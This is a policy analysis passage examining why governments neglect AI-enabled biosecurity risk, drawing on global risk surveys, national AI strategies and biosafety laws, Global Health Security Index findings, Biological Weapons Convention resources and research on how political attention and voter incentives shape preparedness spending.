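Rankings differed considerably by region in 2024. Biorisks made the top ten in Latin America and the Caribbean, and in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. A new pandemic made the top ten in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in sub-Saharan Africa, which ranked it higher than any other region did. Neither made the top ten in Europe and North America, the region with most of the leading AI companies and much of the research on AI-biosecurity risk. Eastern and South-Eastern Asia was the only region with both AI and biorisks in its top ten. Central and Southern Asia, which includes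 India, had neither AI nor biorisks in its top ten.

These results suggest that concern about biological risk isn't limited to rich countries. Respondents in Africa and Latin America may reasonably have had natural outbreaks in mind.

By 2026, biological threats had dropped sharply in the rankings. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026) reports that biorisks and pandemics each fell eight places, to 19th and 20th, while AI rose five places to 12th. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) adds that pandemics and biological threats left the top ten in every region, and that AI-related risks entered it in Europe and North America.

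The United Nations reports that the perceived importance of biorisks and new pandemics fell more than that of any other risk, so they did not drop eight places just because war and financial crisis overtook them. The ranking alone would not have shown this, because the 2024 scores were so close together that a fall of eight places could have meant very little. The United Nations links the fall to the six years that had passed since the Covid-19 pandemic began. While concern about biological threats fell in the two years from 2024, AI models caught up with expert virologists on a demanding test, and specialists found more to worry about.

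The World Economic Forum asked respondents only about severity. They rated 33 risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Three of the risks involve biology, and none ranks near the top.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |
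| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies, including biotechnology | 33 | 25 |

The weapons item had one of the largest falls in the two-year ranking since the previous year. It also covers nuclear weapons and accidents at nuclear plants, so biological weapons alone might rank lower still. The Forum separately asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. About 1% of respondents chose biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, while 4% chose AI and 18% chose "geoeconomic confrontation" (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals).

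The Forum's breakdown lists only the top ten risks for government respondents. They shared the general concern about geoeconomic confrontation and misinformation and, like people in business, were especially worried about an economic downturn. Over a ten-year horizon, they ranked the concentration of strategic resources and technologies tenth. People under 30, few of whom run ministries, are the only group the Forum's commentary mentions as having biological, chemical or nuclear weapons in its top ten. They ranked these weapons tenth over the same horizon.

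### AI and biology in separate boxes

An official who fears that someone will use AI to design a pathogen could express this under any of four items in the World Economic Forum's questionnaire: "adverse outcomes of AI"; biological weapons, which the Forum defines to include both deliberate and accidental releases; frontier technologies, which include biotechnology; and infectious diseases, which include "man-made pathogens". If officials who share this fear spread their answers across the four items, it will hardly show in any of them.

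The UN separates the subjects even further, classing AI as a technological risk and biorisks as societal ones. IISD reports that both were among the eleven risks that the 2024 respondents considered important and poorly prepared for. The list does not show whether any respondents connected the two.

Both organisations also asked how risks lead to one another, which is the closest any of the surveys comes to covering AI and biological risk together. The World Economic Forum showed each respondent ten risks and asked them to choose up to five others that each was likely to trigger. Its map of the answers leaves out any link that fewer than 25% of respondents chose. The map for AI links it to misinformation, unemployment, cyber insecurity, surveillance and several other risks, but not to biological weapons or infectious diseases. Presumably, fewer than a quarter of the respondents who considered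 AI's consequences chose either one.

In the 2024 United Nations survey, the link from biorisks to a new pandemic was one of the three strongest links between risks, but a link from AI to biorisks did not appear among the strongest.

Respondents could make only five choices, so a person who believed that AI raises the risk of a biological attack could still have used all five on jobs, lies, hacking, inequality and surveillance. Even so, this result is better evidence than the rankings that most of these people do not associate AI with the specialists' main concern. The Forum's own chapter on AI follows the same pattern, with sections on labour markets, the loss of human purpose and military use, while the report mentions engineered pathogens in its chapter on quantum technologies.

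### Near or distant

Calling a risk "futuristic" implies that it is distant, and the surveys differ in how well they can test whether officials see it that way. Hatz and colleagues asked about the whole period from 2025 to 2050, so an official who expected the harm in 2026 would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2049. The survey's results therefore cannot show whether officials consider any harm of AI distant.

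In the World Economic Forum's results, AI ranks 30th among risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the biggest rise of any risk. Its average severity rises from 3.50 to 5.28. The Forum takes the low short-term rank to mean either that people see AI's risks as "still relatively distant" or that they count them under more current risks such as misinformation and war. If the second explanation is right, people may think AI is already doing harm, and the results would support the claim less strongly than they first appear to.

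The ten-year rank also suggests that respondents don't dismiss the risk. People who place AI fifth of 33 risks by 2036 expect serious trouble within a period that governments already plan for when they build power stations and hospitals. Their timetable also resembles the one most biosecurity experts gave in early 2025, which soon proved partly wrong.

AI looks like a much more immediate risk when respondents each name the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. It came eighth on that question. The severity ranking averages everyone's ratings, while the crisis question counts only first choices, so a few very worried people can raise a risk's place on the crisis question while barely changing its severity score. An average is therefore a poor guide to whether a government has a few officials who would take up the issue.

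In 2024, the United Nations asked respondents when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a substantial portion of humanity. For AI and frontier technologies, 42% chose the next one to seven years, more than for any other risk, and 41% chose that period for a new pandemic. Respondents saw misinformation as the most immediate risk, with 84% saying it was already having such an impact. The UN lists only the five risks chosen most often for each period, and biorisks are not on any of these lists. The fifth risk for the next one to seven years had 34%, so at most about a third of respondents can have chosen that period for biorisks.

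Biorisks fell eight places between 2024 and 2026 in the ranking of how soon people expect each risk, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). This is the best evidence in any of the surveys that policymakers and the people around them see biological threats as distant. But the drop is probably due in part to other risks rising. Large-scale war rose 16 places, and financial crisis and supply chain collapse rose 12 each. Risks that climb the ranking push others down, even if people expect those others just as soon as before.

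Many respondents expect serious harm from AI within the decade, so "futuristic" is the wrong word for AI risk in general. It fits biological threats a little better, but it suggests that people have never taken them seriously, when in 2024 respondents ranked biorisks above AI. Attention to biorisks seems to have faded as the pandemic receded. An expert who wants to revive it can start from the pandemic, which officials remember, and this is easier than persuading them that an unfamiliar danger exists.

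### Ranks and money

A high rank does not guarantee that a government will act. Respondents to both UN surveys ranked climate change inaction first, and the name of that risk implies that governments have not done enough. A move from 19th to 10th for biorisks might not lead governments to do more about them either.

Respondents might rank biorisks low because they believe health ministries have them under control, so a low rank does not show that governments neglect a risk. The UN tried to measure preparedness separately by asking how well international institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate each risk. In 2024, biorisks scored 4.3, the average for all risks, and AI scored 4.1. Xinhua reports that AI ranked 24th of 28 for preparedness in 2026. Respondents therefore considered preparation for AI weaker than for biorisks, though both questions were about international institutions,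 not their own governments.

Rankings also force respondents to move one risk down in order to move another up, but budgets don't always require that choice, because a single measure, such as disease surveillance, can reduce several risks. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 86% of the 2026 respondents called funding for prevention and risk reduction inadequate, so most apparently wanted more money for prevention overall, not just a different way to divide it.

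The UN warns that risks lower on the list may be less visible but no less dangerous. In reporting that warning, allAfrica notes that issues which draw less attention often lose funding too. If so, the fall in concern about biological threats could matter even to officials who never read the survey.

### What voters think

Elected officials answer to the public, which worries about AI but does not seem to associate it with biological harm. Hatz and colleagues reviewed polls of Americans and found that concern about AI consistently outweighed excitement and that most people wanted regulation. In one study they cite, American voters considered AI's risks to society more likely and more damaging than AI experts did.

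The organisation Seismic surveyed 10,000 members of the public in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland about where AI would do good or harm over the next five years. Respondents expected the greatest benefit in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention", and people with high incomes were more hopeful than the rest. Respondents also rated this area second to last on a list of today's problems, above only AI.

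The wording probably explains some of this. "Pandemic prevention" names a benefit, so people who hear it may think of faster vaccines and better early warning, which AI might well provide. The poll therefore does not show that people considered the danger of misuse and rejected it. Still, it suggests that a politician who proposed rules on AI and biology would have to explain the danger to voters, whereas one who proposed rules on surveillance or misinformation could assume that voters already knew the problem.

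## What national strategies and laws leave out

The claim that "most countries" neglect AI-biosecurity risk is based on what governments thought worth including in their strategies and laws, rather than on surveys of officials' concerns.

### None out of 38

Tina Wünn's 2024 review for NTI, which assessed 141 countries, is still the broadest. About 38 of those countries (27%) had a national AI strategy, and none of the strategies addressed biosecurity. Neither did the two regional documents she names, a draft African Union policy and a guide to AI governance and ethics from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

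The result of none out of 38 is striking, even if the count is off by one or two. Errors are possible because people use "biosecurity" in different ways. Australian officials who spoke to the US Government Accountability Office for *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) used it to include state governments' response to animal diseases. A strategy could therefore mention biosecurity only in reference to animal diseases, or discuss biological weapons without using the word.

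Strategies in the Global North have similar gaps. Wünn adds that they mostly cover reporting requirements and plans to assess risks, if they mention biosecurity at all, and that most exclude small and narrow AI models. Biological design tools are narrow by definition, so a government that copied these strategies would still miss much of the problem.

Governments have written a good deal of AI policy since 2024. Kenya now has an AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, and India published AI governance guidelines in 2025. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy before adoption because of concerns about the integrity of its evidence. Masisi, Atsama Amougou and colleagues (2026) partly update Wünn's count for Africa in *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*. They chose documents for their relevance and did not try to cover every country, but the AI strategies they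 examined all had the same omission.

### Between the AI strategy and the biosafety law

Masisi and colleagues also read biosafety laws, which a review of AI strategies would miss. Four countries illustrate what they found.

| Country | What the AI text covers | What the biosafety law covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Computing infrastructure, Nigerian-built models, and AI in farming, health, education and government | Genetically modified organisms and, since 2019, gene editing and synthetic biology |
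| Kenya | Flexible rules that favour innovation, private investment and software businesses | Contained use, import, transit and release of genetically modified organisms |
| South Africa | Ethical use, transparency and accountability in the public sector (draft only) | Production, use and release of genetically modified organisms |
| Ethiopia | Principles for trustworthy AI, and its use in health, defence and public administration | Import, export, transit, contained use and release of modified organisms |

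National AI strategies and biosafety laws leave a gap when someone uses AI to design a genetic sequence. The strategies treat the tool as ordinary software, and the laws mostly apply only once there is a physical organism. South Africa's biosafety law, for example, has no procedure for assessing a sequence that exists only on a computer. Many biosafety laws have this gap because they implement the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty about living modified organisms rather than digital sequences.

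Nigeria comes closest to closing the gap. Its biosafety agency already has authority over synthetic biology, and its AI strategy includes a formal framework for assessing and classifying risks. But the strategy has no provision on AI-assisted biological design, so the agency's authority and the risk framework aren't connected. Nigeria might be able to connect them without a new law if the agency and the ministry responsible for AI agreed on who should review design tools.

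Data protection laws don't fill the gap either. They protect personal information, which can include a patient's genome but not the genome of a virus. Masisi and colleagues found no such law that treats genetic sequences or protein structures as a separate kind of data with risks of its own.

Biosafety committees review experiments before they start, so they could look at the design stage. But none of the rules that Masisi and colleagues reviewed explicitly requires researchers to tell a committee when they have used AI to design an experiment. A committee could fix this by adding a question to its application form, though its members would find it harder to understand the answers.

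### What African governments write about instead

African governments write about AI mainly as a source of growth. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read the strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated all thirteen national strategies high for their emphasis on development, and six of them low on safety. The risks that governments did raise were overwhelmingly near-term harms such as disinformation, loss of privacy, biased algorithms, cyberattacks and lost jobs. American local officials listed much the same risks in surveys.

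Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often contain aspirations a government can't carry out in the near term. Speeches suggest that some strategies also overstate the government's interest in safety. Iluobe and Selvan rated Ethiopia's strategy medium to high on safety but its leaders' public statements low. This year the Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

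Iluobe and Selvan's essay also shows how easily biology drops out of the discussion. They divide the risks of AI into near-term ones and "structural" ones, such as the concentration of power or systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Neither group includes biological weapons. They clearly take advanced AI seriously, so we can't assume that a ministry leaves biology out because it considers advanced AI science fiction.

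Many countries have no work on AI safety, which is enough to explain why they don't address biosecurity as part of it. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) cites an index of responsible AI in 138 countries, in which Africa had the lowest average score for safety, accuracy and reliability. In 30 African countries, the index found no evidence of local efforts to advance discussion of AI safety.

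### The African Union and ASEAN

According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), the African Union's AI strategy covers five areas: development benefits, technical capability, risk reduction, and cooperation with industry and between countries. Its approach to risk emphasises human rights, inclusion and African cultural values. The Union's development agency has since produced an AI roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which would create a continental standard for certifying AI. Masisi and colleagues note that the roadmap has no guidelines for screening genetic sequences.

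The same gap appears on the biological side. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, has a biosafety and biosecurity roadmap for 2026 to 2030. Masisi and colleagues report that its certification tracks cover only physical containment and laboratory safety, with no training in auditing AI design tools. The biosecurity specialists who wrote the roadmap already knew that biological threats matter, and they wrote it years after the release of ChatGPT. They may have thought AI was a distant problem or decided to get basic laboratory safety and security right first.

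*Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence* (Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony, 2025) describes a similar split in Southeast Asia, where rules for AI and for the life sciences often operate in isolation. Standards for dual-use research are new and vary widely between countries. The paper proposes that ASEAN use bodies it already has or plans to have, including a Biosafety and Biosecurity Network that was due to start soon at the time of writing in December 2025. The proposal is modest, since it calls for structured discussion and self-regulation before any binding rule. But a network of laboratory specialists may be a better place to raise AI-biosecurity risk than a general guide to AI ethics.

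### India

India is further along, at least in its written policy. Sarawagi and Namdeo note that its 2025 AI Governance Guidelines describe AI as a dual-use technology relevant to national security. The guidelines call for ministries, regulators and technical bodies to work together on AI, and they favour building safeguards into high-risk models from the start. An Indian official who wanted to act on AI and biology could cite the guidelines as a mandate, but they don't require anyone to act.

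Other Indian rules apply in part. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires organisations to state a purpose, obtain consent and take reasonable security measures when they handle personal data, including health and genomic data. It does not directly address AI-driven biological design, automated laboratories or dual-use research. The Indian Council of Medical Research's 2023 ethical guidelines keep humans in charge of important medical decisions made with AI, but they cover little beyond healthcare and leave out most basic biology.

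The worst use of AI in biology is already illegal in India. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2005 bans making or possessing biological weapons, whether the design came from a chatbot or a textbook. But such a ban is mostly enforced after someone has started making a weapon, and it does not require anyone to check a DNA order or test a model beforehand. Sarawagi and Namdeo, who do not discuss criminal law, want India to encourage DNA sellers to screen orders and customers, and to develop its own capacity to test AI models for biological threats.

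### Oversight was missing before AI arrived

The Global Health Security Index scores countries on how well prepared they are for epidemics. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produce it, with research by Economist Impact. Its first edition, the GHS Index (2019), found that fewer than 5% of countries provided oversight for dual-use research and that none legally required companies to screen DNA orders. In 92% of countries, it found no evidence of mandatory security checks on people with access to dangerous biological materials. According to NTI's *2021 Global Health Security Index Finds All Countries Remain Dangerously Unprepared* (2021), the second edition covered 195 countries and found that 94% still had no national oversight of dual-use research.

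In 2019, before ChatGPT, almost no country oversaw the kind of research that AI now speeds up. Policymakers then had hardly any AI-biosecurity risk to misjudge, so something other than a view of AI as "futuristic" must have caused that gap in oversight. Such a view might help explain why the gap has lasted.

The newest figures come from a separate edition for Africa, published in July 2026. SABC News' *Africa’s expanding laboratories outpace biosecurity safeguards* (2026) reports that the average score for oversight of dual-use research was 1.9 out of 100. Biosecurity as a whole scored 14.9, up from 6 in 2021, and 14 of the continent's 54 countries had biosecurity laws or regulations. The average score for detecting and reporting outbreaks rose much more over the same period, from 26.2 to 46.2, according to GHS Index's *AHS Index 2026 In Brief* (2026). African governments were able to act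 on biological threats, and they started with outbreaks, which they had recently experienced.

Critics of the index often mention that its 2019 edition ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second, shortly before Covid-19 killed very large numbers of people in both. This is a good reason not to treat an overall score as a prediction of how a country will perform, but it matters less for a count of how many countries have a particular law.

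That count also has weaknesses. The index uses public sources, as allAfrica's *Africa's Health Defenses Have Improved but Its Funding Has Not* (2026) notes of the African edition, so it will miss any rule that a defence ministry keeps secret. The count also depends on how biosafety law is defined. SABC News reports that ten African countries have biosafety legislation or regulations in force, yet Masisi and colleagues name eight without trying to be exhaustive. Most of those eight countries' laws concern genetically modified organisms, while the index presumably covers something closer to laboratory safety. NTI also published Wünn's count, so the two findings are less independent than they appear.

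Another objection is that the index measures poor countries against the priorities of rich ones. The African edition partly addresses this. A reference group of African public health leaders advised on the project, and GHS Index's *About the AHS Index* lists biosecurity and biosafety among the priority areas the group chose. The group's members are mostly health specialists and may not speak for finance ministers, but their choice is a reason to doubt that concern about biosecurity has to come from outside Africa.

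### How to measure governance lag

To measure governance lag, a researcher has to pick a system, then find when people in the country could first use it and when a rule first covered it.

The last date is the hardest to determine. It should be the day a rule takes effect, because governments announce many rules that never do. A rule can reasonably be said to cover the system if an official could use it to demand something of the developer, seller or user because of the biological risk. If no rule passes this test, the lag has not ended, and the researcher can give only its minimum length.

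In June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to reach "high" capability in biology, as Trajano and colleagues recount. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the system as having "high" capability, although it did not have definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Paying users began to get access on 17 July 2025. OpenAI delayed the release in the European Economic Area and Switzerland but not in Kenya, so Kenya's lag for ChatGPT agent starts in July 2025.

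Kenya had launched its AI strategy that March, but the strategy is not a law and does not deal with biological design. The Biosafety Act of 2009 would cover a modified organism made with the agent's help, but not the agent or the design. The review Masisi and colleagues published on 28 August 2026 still listed no Kenyan rule on AI-assisted biological design. By the test above, the lag was at least 13 months and had not ended.

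If the 2009 Act is enough, there was never any lag, because Kenya had the rule 16 years before it had the system. If strategies count, the lag is also zero. The lag for one system in one country therefore ranges from zero to more than a year depending on what counts as a rule, so the claim that governance is lagging means little unless it specifies a definition.

Thirteen months is also a short time for passing a law. A parliament that started work on the day OpenAI released the agent could easily have needed longer, however worried its members were. In the meantime, OpenAI's own safeguards applied to Kenyan users, although Kenya had no say in them.

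A lag in governance can also begin long before the AI systems it now affects. Oversight of dual-use research would cover much AI-assisted work, and most countries lacked it long before chatbots could help with biology. Measuring the lag from the release of ChatGPT agent would make this long-standing gap look like a recent failure to keep up with AI.

### What an omission proves

A strategy may leave out biosecurity because policymakers had little concern about it, or because the strategy was written when the risk seemed more distant. South Africa's draft framework dates from 2024, when most experts thought AI was years from matching virologists on difficult laboratory questions. Its drafters could have read all the available evidence and reasonably left biology for a later version.

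The division of work between ministries may matter more than either. Masisi and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a digital or communications ministry handles AI, an environment ministry handles biosafety, and the defence or security services handle biosecurity. Officials in the digital ministry may have left out biological weapons because another part of government is responsible for them. Each ministry could take the risk seriously and still reasonably assume that another is dealing with it.

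Governments may also rely on general law, as India can with its 2005 Act. Botswana's Biological and Toxin Weapons (Prohibition) Act regulates dangerous agents and toxins. Governments also sometimes express concern outside their AI strategies. The *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) from the Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership of governments and other bodies, deals specifically with the age of AI. It supports the Tianjin guidelines, ten principles intended to prevent the misuse of bioscience and strengthen its governance within countries. A review of AI strategies could count a member government as silent because its strategy never mentions biology, even if that government supported the statement.

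Senegal's strategy pays little attention to safety of any kind, so its omission of biosecurity is unsurprising. Nigeria's omission is more informative, because its drafters had a formal scheme for classifying risks and the country's biosafety law already covers synthetic biology. They still made no provision for AI-assisted biological design, which suggests that they either did not think of biology or ranked it below the risks they included, though it is unclear which.

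In 2021, countries averaged 29.6 out of 100 on the GHS Index measures most relevant to a biological catastrophe. The index interprets this as a sign that governments have not made such events a priority. That may well be true, but the scores don't establish it, because a low score could equally reflect a lack of capacity.

Comparing successive versions of the same document would be more informative than reading any single one. If South Africa rewrites its withdrawn policy, its drafters will know that an AI model has matched expert virologists and that developers now add biological safeguards to their products. If they leave biology out again, and no other ministry has taken it on, it will be much harder to attribute the omission to when the policy was written.

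## Limits of money, staff and political attention

A government may leave AI-biosecurity risk out of its plans because it has nobody to do the work. Sarawagi and Namdeo gave limited resources as one reason for the neglect they describe, and this explanation is better supported than their claim that officials find the risk futuristic.

### Four weaknesses in African oversight

Masisi and colleagues, who found little about AI-assisted biology in African laws and strategies, also identify four features of institutions there that make technology more likely to outpace oversight. These "structural exposure points" are divided mandates, uneven capacity, dependence on foreign technology, and little AI expertise among the people who review biological research.

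Dividing work between ministries causes problems during incidents as well as when officials write strategies. If an intruder tampers with a laboratory's genetic sequence files, both the cybersecurity and biosafety authorities need to know. In many countries the two have separate reporting channels, so one of them may learn of the incident late or receive incomplete information.

What countries lack is mostly people. National authorities often have few inspectors and little access to advanced genetic forensics. Many laboratories rely on part-time or informally trained staff for biosafety, and the profession offers few clear career paths, which presumably makes it hard to keep good staff. Computing is also scarce. Masisi and colleagues cite a study of drug-resistant infections in Africa, which found that only about 10% of researchers had access to high-performance computers.

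Many African laboratories also order DNA from foreign companies and run software on foreign servers. A scientist might design a sequence in one country, have it made in another and test it in a third. In practice the foreign supplier decides which orders to check, and an African regulator may not know what standard it applies, which matters most when the supplier is careless.

The lack of AI expertise comes from how people are trained. Biosafety courses cover pathogens, containment and waste disposal, while AI governance courses cover bias, privacy and transparency. A reviewer who has taken only biosafety courses can check whether a laboratory is safe, but may not notice how much an AI tool contributed to the experiment's design.

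More money would help with some of these problems by paying for inspectors and training, though training takes time. Getting ministries to share information costs little, but someone senior has to make them do it. No plausible budget would end a small country's dependence on foreign DNA suppliers within a few years.

The review by Masisi and colleagues is good evidence that capacity is short. But they did not count inspectors or compare budgets, so the review can't show how short capacity is or how much of the governance lag the shortage explains. They also list "competing health and development priorities" among the reasons countries often fail to consider these risks when they put international norms into practice. Sarawagi and Namdeo make a similar claim about priorities. Masisi and colleagues drew theirs from documents and did not ask officials.

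### Five people for 189 countries

A country that lacks expertise might look to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) for help. Unlike the treaty that bans chemical weapons, the BWC has no organisation to carry it out, only an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which the member countries created in 2006 and fund themselves. The 2022 review conference increased the unit's staff from three to four, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). By December 2025 it had five staff and an intern, judging by the names in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

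These five people serve 189 member countries. They organise the treaty's meetings, encourage more countries to join, and collect the annual declarations that members make about their laboratories, outbreaks and laws. A record 113 countries submitted one for 2024. The unit also runs a database of requests for help and offers to provide it. Its staff are unlikely to be able to follow the progress of AI models as well and advise a health ministry on what to do about them.

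Donors pay for much of the practical help countries get in applying the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), reports that several African members said they needed help applying the treaty at home. The treaty's support unit sought money for this from the Global Partnership, an international group that funds work against weapons of mass destruction. Canada is now spending $4.5 million on similar work in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific, according to the Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa and the* (2026). The project covers legal advice, training and national coordination until March 2029, at about $1.5 million a year across the three regions. A country that writes a law with this help will still have to pay its own inspectors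 after the project ends.

The treaty also gets too little of diplomats' time. The 2022 conference created a working group to strengthen it and, citing member countries' limited money and staff, gave the group 15 days a year. If the group split those days equally among its seven topics, science and technology would get about two days a year to cover everything new in biology, including AI.

More staff would not resolve the political disagreements between countries. The annual meeting in December 2025, attended by 119 delegations, was due to last three days, but the delegations adopted their final report on the first day without agreeing on a programme of work or rules of procedure. The agenda had included budgetary matters. Countries that cannot agree on how to run a meeting are unlikely to agree on a larger budget, so the shortage of resources in this case is partly a result of political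 disagreement.

The working group has done better, and by August 2026 it had agreed, or nearly agreed, on 93.5% of its draft report. But it has only five working days left, in December. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings for two decades, doubts in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that many countries would pay for four more years of talks if this attempt fails. To avoid the expense of a formal meeting, the negotiators have already agreed that members could meet "informally" to fill a vacancy on a planned science committee.

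### New duties and smaller budgets

Richer countries can afford specialist bodies to test AI models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests commercial models for biological and other security risks. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that in 2025 the government gave both bodies more to do while proposing to cut NIST's budget.

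The AI Action Plan gave NIST and CAISI the lead role in testing the most capable models, along with new tasks such as monitoring AI developments abroad. The president's budget proposal for the 2026 fiscal year would have cut NIST's budget by $325 million, or nearly 30%, and reportedly eliminated almost 500 full-time jobs. It would also have cut $18 billion from the National Institutes of Health, $3.6 billion from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and $240 million from the office that prepares for health emergencies.

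Congress sets the budget, so these proposed cuts show what the White House was willing to give up, not what the agencies lost. CSIS expected CAISI to avoid the worst of them. NIST was still strained, because it later received the job of running the new DNA screening policy without enough money to do it. CAISI also has to compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more.

The White House justified the cut to NIST by citing the agency's support for what it called a "radical climate agenda". If that was the reason, the problem was that biosecurity shared a budget with work the president disliked. The government treated AI-biosecurity risk as important in its own plan, and in that case a better briefing on biological risk would not have resolved the objection to NIST's other work.

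Cuts in rich countries also affect poor ones. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. Masisi and colleagues list treaty obligations, serious outbreaks and donor-supported health programmes among the reasons many African countries adopted or updated their biosafety rules over the past two decades. If aid for these programmes falls, a country may lose the staff who enforce its rules, even if the rules stay in place.

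### How an issue reaches a minister

Ministers have limited time as well as limited money. A new rule on DNA orders needs somebody to draft it, argue for it in cabinet and defend it in parliament, and a health minister dealing with a strike, a drug shortage and an election may not have time for it.

Political scientists call this competition for official attention agenda-setting. In the 1980s, the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments act on an issue when officials recognise a problem, a workable policy is ready, and the politics favours action, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window, and these windows tend to close quickly. By this account, DNA screening in the United States met the first two conditions, with a recognised problem and a draft law, but Congress had yet to find the time and the will to act.

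A focusing event often opens a policy window. The American political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term for sudden, fairly rare events that do visible harm and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Plane crashes and earthquakes are examples. AI-biosecurity risk has had no such event. AI models score higher on tests every few months, which worries specialists, but no single result has given a minister a reason to put other work aside that day.

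Africa's recent history fits this account. Ebola and Covid-19 helped bring about new biosafety rules, and Covid-19 brought money for diagnostics, genetic sequencing and laboratories. Much less went into oversight of the possible misuse of such equipment, which is probably why African countries' scores for detecting outbreaks rose so much more than their biosecurity scores. Everyone had learned from the epidemics that slow detection kills people, but not what risks dual-use research poses.

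American spending changed in a similar way after the attacks of September 2001. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. But total spending on preparedness, including grants to fire departments, most of which were related to terrorism, roughly doubled from $1.75 per person to $3.55.

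These figures come from a study of disaster policy that also included interviews with officials at FEMA, the American disaster agency. The officials said that after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew, critics concentrated on how badly the government had helped the victims, and that this was one reason the agency focused increasingly on relief. After a biological scare, the public might well demand more vaccines and hospital beds rather than the rules on AI models that some specialists expect. Officials would be most likely to adopt a rule on models if someone had already drafted it.

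### Votes for relief and none for preparedness

The same study offers a reason why elected politicians might neglect preparedness even when they understand its value. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined data on disaster damage, federal spending and votes in 3,141 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They left out Alaska for lack of county results. For each election, they examined federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county over the previous three years, and whether the president's party then did better there.

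They compared each county mainly with itself at other elections, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the result. They also adjusted for national swings, and for each county's previous vote because governments sent more relief to counties that already supported them.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. They estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished the project within a single presidential term.

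Yet preparedness was a much better investment than relief. Each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total, assuming a 4% interest rate and investments that lose 6% of their value each year. These estimates are rough. The study's margin of error for the first cycle runs from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. Additional spending would probably prevent less damage per dollar if the government had already funded the most urgent projects. Nevertheless, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

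Healy and Malhotra also divided relief into payments to individuals, such as compensation for a farmer's lost crops, and spending on communities, such as clearing debris. Only the payments to individuals won votes. This complicates the usual conclusion that voters are shortsighted, because they may have responded to receiving money rather than to the timing of the help. Either explanation suggests that DNA screening would win few votes, since it is preventive and gives individuals nothing directly. Vaccination is also preventive, but each family receives something from it.

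The benefits of screening are also harder to demonstrate than those of a flood wall, which can visibly hold back a flood. If a screening rule prevents an epidemic, the minister responsible can't prove that there would have been one.

Other researchers think voters are less of an obstacle. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who argue that legislators typically underestimate how much the public cares about preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports a study in which Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that people opposed spending on preparedness because they lacked information about its benefits or misunderstood them, not because they had never lived through a disaster.

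The two sets of findings can both be true, since people may favour preparedness when a researcher asks but forget about it when they vote. Showing legislators the polls might be enough to persuade them if they are wrong to think preparedness loses votes, but not if they are right about how people vote. All this evidence is about natural disasters in the United States, where voters are familiar with hazards such as hurricanes. Politicians elsewhere may answer to a party or a donor more than to voters, but politicians everywhere find it hard to take credit for preventing a disaster.

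### A ministry with $200,000

Even if a minister has the time and no election to worry about, whether AI-biosecurity risk should come first depends on what else the money could buy. The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a health ministry has $200,000 to spend this year. Vaccination saves one life for every $2,000, so the money would save 100 lives. A rule on DNA screening would also cost $200,000 a year. The country faces a 1% chance each year of a human-caused epidemic that would kill 100,000 of its citizens, and the rule would lower that chance to 0.98%. The rule would therefore save an expected 20 lives a year (0.0002 × 100,000), a fifth as many as vaccination.

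Even a minister who accepts all the specialists' numbers would find vaccination the better use of the money by five to one. Vaccination would also give her results to point to every year, while the rule would prevent an epidemic only about once in 5,000 years.

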